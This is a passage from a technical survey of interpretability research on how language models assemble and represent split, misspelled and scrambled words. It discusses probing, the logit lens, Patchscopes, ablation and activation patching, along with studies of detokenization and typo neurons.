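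Researchers studying garbled text want to find the word's identity in the model's hidden states, so they could use the control task as the main test. They would give each clean word a random label, train a probe only on clean words, and test it on garbled ones. The probe could not learn to unscramble words from this training, so if it gave "dtcoor" the label of "doctor", the hidden states for the two strings must hold the word's identity in a similar form.

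A probe's failure would be harder to interpret, because probes often do worse when the input changes. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict the proficiency of language learners. Their average score fell from 0.587 to 0.379 on texts unlike those used in training, and their lead over a simple baseline fell from 0.141 to 0.043. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reported milder drops for probes that flag false medical answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, scores fell by about 0.03 on a new specialty and about 0.10 on a new writing style, but the drops varied a good deal between datasets.

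Vafa and colleagues point out that even when probing succeeds, probes may be able to predict many different things from the same hidden states, and probing can't identify which of them the model relies on.

### Reading hidden states as words

The logit lens skips a model's remaining layers and applies its final step to an earlier hidden state:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h).$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token. The method requires no training, but it estimates the next token, not the word the model has just read. After "The doctro", it might show "said" or "who" even if the model has recognized "doctor". The result is therefore informative mainly when "doctor" does appear. The lens is also unreliable in early layers, where a model would probably start to assemble the word.

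Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) address some of these problems by using the model itself to put its hidden state into words. The method saves a hidden state from one prompt and inserts it into another. The second prompt might be "cat → cat; river → river; ?", with the saved state replacing the one at the question mark. The model then continues as usual. In four models, this recovered the next-token prediction better than the logit lens from the tenth layer up, but not in the earlier layers.

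To study names of several tokens, Patchscopes took the state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B and inserted it into a prompt that asks for a description. States from the first three layers led to descriptions of a country, those from the next two to a royal title, and the one from the sixth to Diana herself. The model seemed to be combining the pieces of the name from right to left, and one would look for a similar process with do/ct/ro.

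One could take the hidden state of a garbled country name, such as "Fncare", and insert it in place of X in "The capital of X is". If the model continues with "Paris", its later layers must be able to use that state much as they use the one for "France". The state should come from a neutral sentence such as "My cousin moved to Fncare", because in a question about capitals the model may already have worked out "Paris" and stored it in that state.

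Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information. Those layers might finish unscrambling the word, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the saved state already represented "France". In a test with factual questions, the researchers counted a success if the answer appeared within 20 tokens after insertion at any layer. This allows many attempts, so a baseline with random letters should allow the same number.

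### Ablation

Ablation means switching off part of a model to find out what that part was needed for. Researchers can replace the part's output with zeros, but using its average output over many texts is slightly better because zero has no special meaning inside a model.

The ablation has to hurt performance on garbled text much more than on clean text. Suppose a model answers 95% of clean questions and 80% of garbled ones. If the ablation lowers these scores to 45% and 30%, we can conclude only that the removed part matters for answering questions. If the scores fall to 93% and 30%, the part does something that garbled text requires. A further control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen parts. Researchers have used ablation this way to look for attention heads and neurons that help with typos.

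Specific damage still fits more than one explanation, because a model using surface statistics would also need some part to pick up the fragments. A better test would use clean text to find the directions in the hidden states that distinguish "doctor" from other words, then remove them while the model reads "dtcoor". If the model uses a shared representation, it should stop recognizing both "doctor" and "dtcoor" but still recognize "window" and "wnidow". If it uses surface statistics, its answers about "dtcoor" should stay mostly the same.

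A model component may be important even if ablating it has no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads that take over when other heads fail. One study found that backup heads made up for about 70% of the loss, so performance fell by only about 30% of what the ablated component had contributed. Some heads normally lower performance, so removing them raises it.

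### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a different run of the same model. To test whether a model treats "Fncare" as France, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "My cousin moved to Fncare" and save the hidden state at the last piece of the garbled word, after layer 12.
2. Run it on "My cousin moved to Germany. The capital of that country is" and, after layer 12, replace the state at "Germany" with the saved one.
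3. Compare the scores for "Paris" and "Berlin" with those from an unchanged run.

The second run differs from the unchanged one only in the copied state, so that state must cause any change in the answer. This is why patching, unlike probing, supports causal claims. If the same copied state also makes "French" the answer to a question about the language, while the answer to a question about the currency stays "euro", surface statistics become a poor explanation, because the fragments would need a separate link to every answer.

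A patch can fail simply because it was made at the wrong layer. The model may not have joined the word's pieces yet if the layer is too early, and if it is too late, attention will already have moved the relevant information to the words after "Germany". Researchers therefore usually try many layers. They have already used patching on correctly spelled words split into several tokens.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the direction of copying determines what the test shows. Copying a state from a working run into a failing one tests whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying from the failing run into the working one tests whether the original state was *necessary*. Suppose a tokenizer cuts "Fncare" into Fn/care. If later layers need both states, copying only one into the failing run restores nothing, but replacing either one in the working run spoils the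 answer. If either state is enough, copying one restores the answer and replacing one has no effect.

A patch can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, copying activations into "The Colosseum is in" from "The Louvre is in" reveals where the model handles the landmark, while copying them from an Italian translation reveals where it handles the language. Similarly, patching between "France" and "Fncare" does not separate the word from its spelling, but patching between "Fncare" and "Gnamrey" changes the country and keeps the garbling.

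The choice of score can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference between two logits (the scores before softmax), here "Paris" minus "Berlin". But a patch that merely damages the run will lower "Berlin" and so raise the difference, so one should also check each logit separately. Probabilities exaggerate some effects, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of score and the method of corrupting the input could both change the conclusions.

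Recent work has examined whether patched states are realistic. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often produce hidden states unlike any the model forms naturally. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews two related problems. Copying only some directions of a hidden state can activate a normally dormant pathway, though researchers disagree about how often this happens. Patching results also include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and copied states. Patching may therefore be least reliable for heavy zalgo, if it moves a word's hidden state far from the clean one.

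A single patching result isn't enough to tell a shared word representation from surface statistics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new sets of prompts, and control patches from unrelated states. For "Fncare", one control would be to patch in a state from a string of random letters, which shouldn't make the model output "Paris".

### Joining a probe to an intervention

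The best-known precedent for combining these methods is Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next legal move in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, and only 0.02% when the training data left out one of the four opening moves, so it hadn't just memorized games. A probe with one hidden layer classified squares as black, white or empty with as little as 1.7% error, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then altered the hidden states until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed. The model's predictions mostly switched to moves that were legal on the new board, with 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. *Emergent Linear Representations in World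 Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a linear probe is enough if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the board layout. Others doubt how much of the model's behavior the board representation explains. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that Othello-GPT also uses brittle heuristics, and *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* reports that a version trained on championship games failed immediately when its preferred moves were replaced with others, while one trained on random games did not. In Vafa and colleagues' labelling test, a transformer trained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at treating games with the same board alike (0.70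 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). The trained models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves.

The same combination could work for garbled words. Researchers would train a probe on clean text to tell "France" from "Germany", then alter the hidden state for "Fncare" until the probe classifies it as "Germany". If the model's answer for the country's capital changes from "Paris" to "Berlin", the model is using directions for the garbled word that it also uses for the clean one.

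Vafa and colleagues' result suggests also checking how precisely a model represents a word, because the representation may be only as precise as predicting the next token requires. After "dtcoor", a rough idea of someone who works in medicine might be nearly as useful for prediction as "doctor". Questions with different answers for doctors and nurses would show whether the model represents "doctor" or only the rough idea.

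### What each explanation predicts

These predictions are for garbled forms that training text is unlikely to contain, since recall and a shared representation can overlap for common typos.

| Test | Recall | Surface statistics | Shared representation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, with random letters as a baseline | No better than the baseline | Better where fragments or context narrow down the answer | Better on most tasks that the model can do with the clean word |
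| New label taught on the clean word | Guessing | Guessing | The label carries over |
| Cosine with the clean word, compared with other words in the same sentence | No higher | Higher only as far as shared fragments explain | Clearly higher, even than for look-alike words |
| Probe trained only on clean words | Near chance | Near chance, or confuses look-alike words | Identifies the word |
| Logit lens | Clean word absent | Clean word usually absent | Clean word may appear, but its absence means little |
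| Patchscopes, with the state taken from a neutral sentence | Unrelated output | A few associated words | The word and facts about it |
| Ablation of the directions that identify the clean word | No reading to disrupt | Garbled answers mostly survive | Clean and garbled forms fail together, and other words survive |
| Patching the garbled word's state into another run | Answers don't change to fit the word | Answers to some questions change | Answers to most questions change, as with the clean word |

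## How does a model assemble a word from broken pieces?

Correctly spelled words often reach a model in pieces too. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n/ort/he/astern and "patrolling" into pat/rolling, and neither half of "patrolling" is related to patrols. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 80,606 multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles totaling about 256,000 tokens. They treated anything between two spaces as a word, so the count includes short words with a comma attached. Even so, a model that couldn't combine the pieces would often misread ordinary text, which would raise its training loss.

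Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, trace the term "detokenization" to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", although the tokenizer had cut it into Libert/arian. They looked for detokenization in the weights of GPT-2, without running the model. They calculated how strongly the first attention layer would match one token with another. In two of the attention heads, the best match for "iens" was " sap", the first half of "sapiens". In one of those heads, the best match for "tarian" was "Liber". The weights also favour tokens a short distance back, whatever those tokens are, so an "iens" that directly follows " sap" will tend to draw information from it. A model can learn such pairings from ordinary text.

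### Reading the whole word from its last piece

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on detokenization, mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They focused on the hidden state at a word's last piece, the first position that can draw on all the pieces.

They first tested whether that hidden state differs between words and nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens, then made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier labelled each test item as a word or nonword according to the four most similar hidden states in its training set. It did little better than chance in the first layers, improved quickly between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the next-to-last piece of longer words, accuracy reached only 61%.

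Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the classifier detects whole words, not just pieces that often occur together, because the earlier pieces of a word also often occur together. This argument is only partly convincing, because un/h can continue in many more ways than un/h/appiness, so an unfinished word gives less evidence of any kind. The hidden state might only reflect how familiar a sequence is. That would also fit the classifier's mistakes, since it labelled the rare word "Unitarianism" as a nonword and the invented "nonwith" as a word.

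The next experiment tested whether the hidden state identifies the particular word. Kaplan and colleagues took words that are normally single tokens, such as "cats", and split them at random into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They fed in each split word after the 100 tokens that preceded it in a Wikipedia article. They then compared the hidden state with the model's input embeddings, using a version of the logit lens that shows the current word instead of the next one. At layer 15, the closest embedding was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. For 93.2% of the words, the original word's embedding was the closest in at least one layer.

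Counting a success at any of the 32 layers barely inflates the score, because 32 random picks from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would include the right one about 0.1% of the time. The model also could not have been guessing mainly from the article, because removing that context lowered the rates only slightly.

Words that always take several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues tested them with Patchscopes. They inserted the hidden state from a word's last piece as a single input vector into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. For 77.4% of the words, it succeeded with the vector from at least one layer. The other 22.6% may have no whole-word representation in the model, as the paper suggests, but the model may instead spread that representation over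 several positions, or the prompt may fail to extract it.

When the model repeats "unhappiness" from one vector, that vector must hold enough information to produce un/h/appiness. Feucht and colleagues' main finding makes it less likely that the vector holds the three pieces as a list. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to read nearby tokens from a hidden state. At the last piece of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. For example, "Star" became hard to read from the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars". Other tokens did not show this drop.

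Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure, a slightly strong term because a linear probe can miss information that has changed form, and Kaplan and colleagues' results imply that the pieces can often still be recovered at layers 5 to 7 of the same model. But if the pieces become hard to read separately while the model can still produce the whole word, a list of pieces is a poor description of what the vector holds.

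Feucht and colleagues also tried to use erasure to list the words and phrases that a model treats as units. They scored each sequence of tokens by how much harder its tokens became to read between layers 1 and 9, and lowered the score if tokens outside the sequence also became harder to read. In the 500 articles, this method found 1,808 sequences for Llama 2 7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But the list included fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, and others were phrases such as "by per capita income". Erasure is therefore clear on average, but it is a poor guide to which words a model has learned.

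### The inner lexicon

Kaplan and colleagues propose that the model has an "inner lexicon", a store of whole words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They place it in the MLP blocks. Leaving out some details, the output of an MLP is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(u)=\sum_i f(k_i\cdot u)\,v_i.$$

Each $k_i$ is a pattern that the input $u$ can match, $f$ turns the strength of the match into a weight, and $v_i$ is the vector that the MLP adds in proportion to that weight. On this account, attention first brings information about the pieces to the last position. That information matches certain patterns, and the MLPs add vectors that represent the whole word.

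This kind of retrieval differs from the recall explanation of how models read garbled text. A model with "cats" in its lexicon could retrieve the word from the pieces "ca" and "ts" even if it had never received the word split that way.

The attention weights are consistent with the first step. In 5,571 two-token words, the second piece attended more to the first piece in layers 1 and 2 than a single-token word attended to the word before it. In layers 3 to 17, it attended less.

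To test the second step, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into eat/ing and found the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of the layers. They could read 85% of the words from the hidden state before setting those outputs to zero, and 18% afterward. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. The drop isn't very surprising, though, because they removed the vectors most similar to the word and then checked whether the hidden state still resembled it.

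A second test avoids this circularity, because its outcome is an answer to a question. The model had to name the capitals of countries whose names are normally single tokens:

| Country name and intervention | Correct capitals |
| --- | --- |
| Whole name | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, with random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, with the MLP outputs that match the country removed | 41% |

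Removing random outputs lowered the score by 14 points, while removing outputs that matched the country lowered it by 47. The model therefore seems to rely on the assembled name when it answers, which is hard to explain by surface statistics.

Kaplan and colleagues also made new vocabulary entries from the assembled vectors, so that the model could handle thousands of multi-token words as single tokens. They left the model's weights unchanged but trained a small adjustment to the new entries. With these entries, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens in Wikipedia text correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original model and 47.3% when the entries were made by averaging the embeddings of the pieces. Later layers can apparently use the assembled vector much as they use an ordinary word's embedding.

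### Pairs of words that share a piece

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to find which parts of the model assemble words. They too split single-token words in two, and they measured success by canonicity, the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state for the same word as a single token. They computed it at the second-to-last layer (layer 30 in Llama 2 7B, counting from zero).

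A high cosine can be misleading, so they checked the canonicity score against the model's predictions. Among the fifth of splits with the highest scores, the model's most probable next token matched the one after the whole word 78% of the time. Among the lowest fifth, which still had an average score of 0.65, it matched only 24% of the time.

After ad/vanced, the model predicts words such as "technology", as it does after the whole word "advanced". But it fails on advance/d, where it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, after show/n, its top prediction is "ights", for "nights". So even when the spelling is correct and the first piece is recognizable, the model has to treat the last piece as the end of a word to assemble the whole.

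To separate what attention does from what the MLP does, Busigin and Pinter built two sets of more than 6,000 pairs, each pair matching a successful split with a failed one. In one set, the two words in each pair shared their second piece, as in po/or (canonicity 0.91) and err/or (0.48). In the other, they shared their first piece, as in fo/lder (0.94) and fo/od (0.51).

They then copied the output of one component at the second piece from the successful run into the failed one. Copying from po/or into err/or should make the model's hidden state resemble "poor", if the copied output carries what "po" contributes. The measure is

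$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{failed}}}{s_{\text{successful}}-s_{\text{failed}}},$$

where $s$ is the similarity to the successful word, here the single token "poor". Replacing the layer 1 attention output raised the average from 0.44 to 0.69, where the successful splits had 0.91. That closes 0.25/0.47, or 53%, of the gap.

| Output copied at the second piece | Different first piece (po/or, err/or) | Same first piece (fo/lder, fo/od) |
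| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, layer 1 | 53% | 1% |
| MLP, layer 1 | Below 28% | 53% |

The 1% is unsurprising, because attention brings in nearly the same information when the first piece is the same. The attention outputs within those pairs had an average similarity of 0.95, so there was little to transfer. But copying the MLP output closed 53% of the gap in those pairs. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries information about the first piece to the second, and that the MLP combines it with the second piece.

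Controls support this. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. Patching also raised the share of failed splits where the model's top prediction matched its top prediction after the other word in the pair, from 3.5% to 27.6%. The same intervention closed only 6.2% of the gap on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", against 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure.

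Three attention heads account for most of the effect. Their outputs point only slightly toward the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads, so the attention step doesn't produce the finished word. The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 both contribute. Removing the layer 1 MLP output at the second piece lowered average canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the layer 0 MLP output had a similar effect.

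That is much earlier than layer 15, where Kaplan and colleagues could most often read the whole word. The two results are compatible because Busigin and Pinter looked for the point where a hidden state has enough information to lead to the right word later. The state may not resemble the word's embedding until many layers after that.

### Does the model look words up or compute them?

Busigin and Pinter dispute that the MLP retrieves stored words. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP output by a factor $\alpha$ and measured canonicity, which rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha=1$, then declined. They argue that retrieving a stored word would have produced a threshold or a step, so the smooth curve rules it out.

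But the smooth curve doesn't show how the MLP chose its output. Suppose an MLP picks a stored vector by an all-or-nothing match, and the experimenter then multiplies that vector by $\alpha$. If it points in the direction of the clean word, and the rest of the hidden state has the same length and is perpendicular to it, the cosine is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}.$$

This is 0 at $\alpha=0$, 0.45 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.71 at $\alpha=1$. It rises without a jump because the lookup took place before the scaling. A better test would gradually weaken the information from "po" before it enters the MLP. If the MLP's output jumped at some point, that would suggest a lookup.

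Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because it can combine several vectors to form a word and because it may store a word in more than one layer. They contrast it with a key-value dictionary. A soft lexicon could easily produce a smooth response rather than an all-or-nothing one, so the two papers disagree less than their wording implies.

Models may do something simpler and roughly add the pieces together. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran the two halves of each of 3,432 words separately through six models and added the resulting vectors. They used most of the words to find the rotation that best aligned these sums with the vectors for the whole words. They then applied the rotation to the remaining sums and tested whether each was closest to the vector for the right word.

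In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sum of the two halves' vectors often matched the whole word's vector in nearly all layers. In Falcon and Qwen 2.5, the match was moderate and weakened in the late layers. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it was weak and almost disappeared after the embeddings, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign of memorization or of a more complicated combination. When they gave the model both halves together, the Llama models also had a good match in their middle layers. Addition can't be the whole process in any model, because it ignores order, so li + mit and mit + li have the same sum. The differences between models suggest that Llama 2, the main model on both sides of the dispute, may not be typical.

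The dispute matters most for unfamiliar words. A model that relies on a stored lexicon could assemble only words it had learned, while one with a general way of combining pieces could also form a useful representation of an invented word. The 22.6% of words that Kaplan and colleagues could not recover are weak evidence for a lexicon, because a general method could also fail on rare words. Feucht and colleagues tested only known names, and they note that plausible fictional towns would be a useful comparison.

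### Other models and longer words

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. The number of layers these steps took varied with the model's positional encoding, which is how a transformer keeps track of token order. Some models add a learned vector for each absolute position, such as "17th token". Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that how well they match depends on the distance between the two tokens. A third method, ALiBi, lowers attention scores as that distance increases.

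The table gives the first layer at which the hidden state at the last piece, copied into a failed run, closed at least 80% of the gap:

| Positional encoding | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotary (six models) | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi (BLOOM) | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute positions (five models) | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

One plausible reason is that a model with rotary encoding can easily attend to "the token just before this one", while a model with absolute positions has to compute which token that is. Busigin and Pinter say they haven't tested this. The comparison covers twelve models, so some other difference between them could also be responsible, but model size seems unlikely. OPT-6.7B, which uses absolute positions, needed ten layers, while Pythia-6.9B, which is similar in size but uses rotary encoding, needed three. The pairings that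 Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2's first attention layer can therefore be only the start of the process in models with absolute positions.

In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden states of all the middle pieces in a successful run with those from a failed one, canonicity fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The middle pieces were the same in both runs, so the drop must have come from information they had received from the first piece. In Llama 2 7B, even six-piece words reached the 80% mark by layer 6.

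An early layer also reveals whether the assembly will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and calculated the direction between their average hidden states:

$$\hat d=\frac{\mu_{\text{successful}}-\mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{successful}}-\mu_{\text{failed}}\rVert}.$$

They then scored each new split by how far its hidden state lay in this direction. For isolated words at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. When they repeated the procedure with words in Wikipedia sentences, the figure was 97%. It was still 91% when they applied the direction found with isolated words to the words in sentences. Across the twelve models, the figure for isolated words ranged from 76% to 94%. These figures exclude the middle three-fifths of the splits,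 where success and failure are harder to tell apart.

### From split words to garbled ones

Next-token training favors this process because failing to assemble a word can raise the loss on the next token. "Corpor" is a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary, and the model usually predicts "ate" after it. When the token is split as cor/por, the predictions are almost the same. When it is split as corpo/r, the loss on the next token would be 9.54 nats higher on average if the text continued as the model predicts after the whole token. The tokenizer doesn't split "corpor", so training never penalizes this failure, but it does penalize similar failures on words that the tokenizer always splits. Peng and colleagues' results also point to pretraining, since base models showed the same patterns as instruction-tuned ones. Detokenization is thus a product of next-token prediction, and it gives a model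 whole-word representations that recall of particular token sequences can't explain.

The same process may also handle garbled text, but this is less certain. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme kind of splitting in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B multiple-choice questions cut into single characters. At the positions of each word's letters, they removed the direction that represents the whole word, from a chosen layer to the last one. Accuracy dropped substantially when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began late. When they blocked attention between letters of the same word in the early layers, accuracy also fell, and they could read fewer words from the hidden states.

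This comes close to the ablation that would separate a shared representation from surface statistics, except that it splits the word into characters (d/o/c/t/o/r) instead of scrambling it ("dtcoor"). On one set of science questions, Yang and colleagues could read 53.8% of the original tokens from Qwen's hidden states at the best layer, and 69.9% from Llama's. Yet splitting the questions into characters lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2.3 points and Llama's by 35.8. Either the method misses many of the words that Qwen assembles, or Qwen doesn't fully depend on them.

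Nearly all of the causal evidence comes from correctly spelled words, whose pieces are all correct and in order. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model often recovers the original word from a misspelling, though less often than from a correctly spelled word that has been split. Zalgo text adds another difficulty because its marks separate the letters. The longest words in Busigin and Pinter's tests had six tokens, while ten marks on each letter can put ten or more tokens between the "d" and the "o" of "doctor".

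## Does a misspelled word end up with the same internal representation as the correct one?

Unlike splitting "cats" into ca/ts, a typo such as "develoment" changes the letters as well as the tokens, so joining de/vel/oment correctly gives a word that doesn't exist. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 7B still represents the typo as "development". They took words of more than four letters that are normally single tokens, and swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter or inserted one. As in their split-word experiment, they counted a success when the hidden state at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the intended word.

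| | Correct spelling, split at random | Misspelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes at the best layer | Over 80% | About 40% |
| Successes in at least one layer | 93.2% | 66% |

The right embedding had to rank above about 32,000 others, including those of look-alike words, so each success is good evidence that the model has connected the typo with the intended word. A failure is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because this kind of test may miss words that a model has assembled, as Yang and colleagues' results for Qwen suggested. Llama 2 7B may therefore be able to read more of these typos than the table shows. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B did better on the same test.

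The typo test included no causal intervention, because Kaplan and colleagues removed MLP outputs only for correctly spelled words. Their experiment with capital cities shows that the model uses the representation of "France" it assembles from two correctly spelled halves, but not that it would use one assembled from "Frnace".

### How similar are the hidden states?

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, measured how close a scrambled word comes to the original at every layer. Their score is the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the original word's single token and the hidden state at the last piece of the scrambled version:

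$$\text{SemRecScore}^{(\ell)}=\cos\big(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{original}},\;h^{(\ell)}_{\text{last piece}}\big).$$

They started with 20,000 samples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and kept 7,556, each with a target word of at least ten letters that the tokenizer leaves whole. They varied the share of the word's inner letters that they shuffled and the share of the sentence's other words that they kept, each at five levels from 0 to 100%. They replaced the missing words with underscores. At 50% scrambling, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They ran all 25 combinations on Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

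In the first layer, the scrambled word's internal state was not very similar to the original's, even when the scrambling was light, but the similarity rose in deeper layers. Wei and colleagues describe words at 25% scrambling as almost perfectly restored by the last layer, while fully scrambled words reached a similarity of only about 0.5. Removing the context made little difference at either level of scrambling.

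In a ten-letter word, 25% scrambling swaps two neighbouring letters, which amounts to an ordinary typo. "Almost perfectly" may also be too strong. In the paper, fully scrambled words score 30% below lightly scrambled ones. If fully scrambled words score 0.5, lightly scrambled ones score about 0.7 or 0.8, depending on whether the 30% is a proportion or a difference in points.

The bigger problem is that Wei and colleagues don't report a score for unrelated words. All the hidden states in a model can share a common part that raises every cosine, so a score of 0.5 might mean that the correct word's representation is half restored or not restored at all. The low scores in the first layer don't settle which, because the common part can grow from layer to layer. Comparing levels of scrambling is safer because it uses the same words in the same sentences, and heavier scrambling does seem to leave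 the states of the scrambled and correct words further apart.

The score is also hard to interpret in the last layers, where a hidden state largely holds the prediction of the next token. A high score may mean that the model predicts the same continuation after "relatinioshp" as after "relationship". This could be a particular problem when underscores replace the context, because the model may predict another underscore whatever word appears between them, which would make the two states more similar.

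Wei and colleagues tried to validate the score by taking the same word at two levels of scrambling and checking whether the version with the lower similarity also changed the model's predictions more. The share of words that passed this test approached 100% as the gap between the levels approached its maximum. But at the maximum gap, every scrambled word passes automatically, because the test compares a fully scrambled word with the original, which has a similarity of 1 and doesn't change the predictions.

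In the 70-billion-parameter model, unlike the two smaller ones, similarity for heavily scrambled words rose and then fell in the later layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that a larger model reinterprets such words as unrelated to the originals. But a better predictor may also take more account of the scrambling when it predicts what comes next, so its late states for clean and scrambled words should differ more even if it has identified the word. The similarity scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

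The same study reports that the last piece of a word attends more to the word's own pieces as scrambling increases. Some of that increase occurs because the measure adds up attention over all the word's pieces, and a clean word has only one. Two heads in the first layer of the smallest model also consistently attend to the pieces when the word is scrambled. This fits the early attention step that Busigin and Pinter found for split words, though Wei and colleagues didn't switch the heads off to see whether the model needs them.

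Zhuo and colleagues report a cosine similarity above 0.6 in most layers between Qwen3-30B's hidden states for clean maths problems and for the same problems with invisible characters added. They give no score for two different problems, so this figure also lacks a baseline. In a single problem with one invisible character after each visible one, the similarity fell as the noisy text got longer. This fall is more informative than the 0.6 figure, and it matches the drop in accuracy on longer texts.

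Zhuo and colleagues mapped attention on text with three invisible characters after each visible one, and found that some heads in Qwen3-14B attend mainly to the visible characters. However, that model did badly even with a single invisible character, and there is no reason to think it did better with three. Heads that pick out the visible characters are evidently not enough for reading the text. They call these measurements initial attempts, and say that the MLPs and the way attention interacts across layers make it hard to conclude more about the mechanism.

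Newer results suggest that cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a model has read scrambled words correctly. Garg and Beck garbled prompts for five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 31B, and compared the hidden states at the end of each prompt with those for the clean version. When they shuffled the inner letters of words, the hidden states often stayed close to the clean ones whether or not the model answered correctly. A linear probe on the full hidden state predicted success better than cosine similarity did. Cosine similarity worked well in their small models trained on number sequences, where it stayed around 0.95 when the model recovered and fell to about 0.40 when it failed.

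Garg and Beck also trained probes to tell garbled prompts from clean ones. The probes scored between 0.96 and 1.00 from the earliest layers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the hidden states for clean and garbled text don't become identical, even though the models often give the same answer to both. A good predictor should retain information about whether the text was garbled, as the earlier example of the half-scrambled question showed, and this is consistent with the shared-representation explanation.

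### Switching off "typo neurons"

If a model has components dedicated to repairing typos, removing them should make it worse at reading misspelled words but not correctly spelled ones. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* looks for such components in ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, the researchers kept only the definitions it could answer correctly without typos, then inserted a random letter or digit into the words that mattered most for the answer.

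A neuron here is one of the match strengths $f(k_i\cdot u)$ in an MLP. For each neuron $n$, the researchers calculated its average activation $s_n$ on three versions of the definitions: clean, misspelled, and correctly spelled but split into as many tokens as the misspelled version. The neuron's typo score is

$$\Delta_n=s_n^{\text{typo}}-\max\big(s_n^{\text{clean}},\,s_n^{\text{split}}\big).$$

A neuron that averages 0.2 on clean text, 0.9 on split words and 1.0 on typos scores only 0.1, because it mostly responds to splitting. One that averages 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 scores 0.7. The researchers called the top-scoring 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons" and set their outputs to zero.

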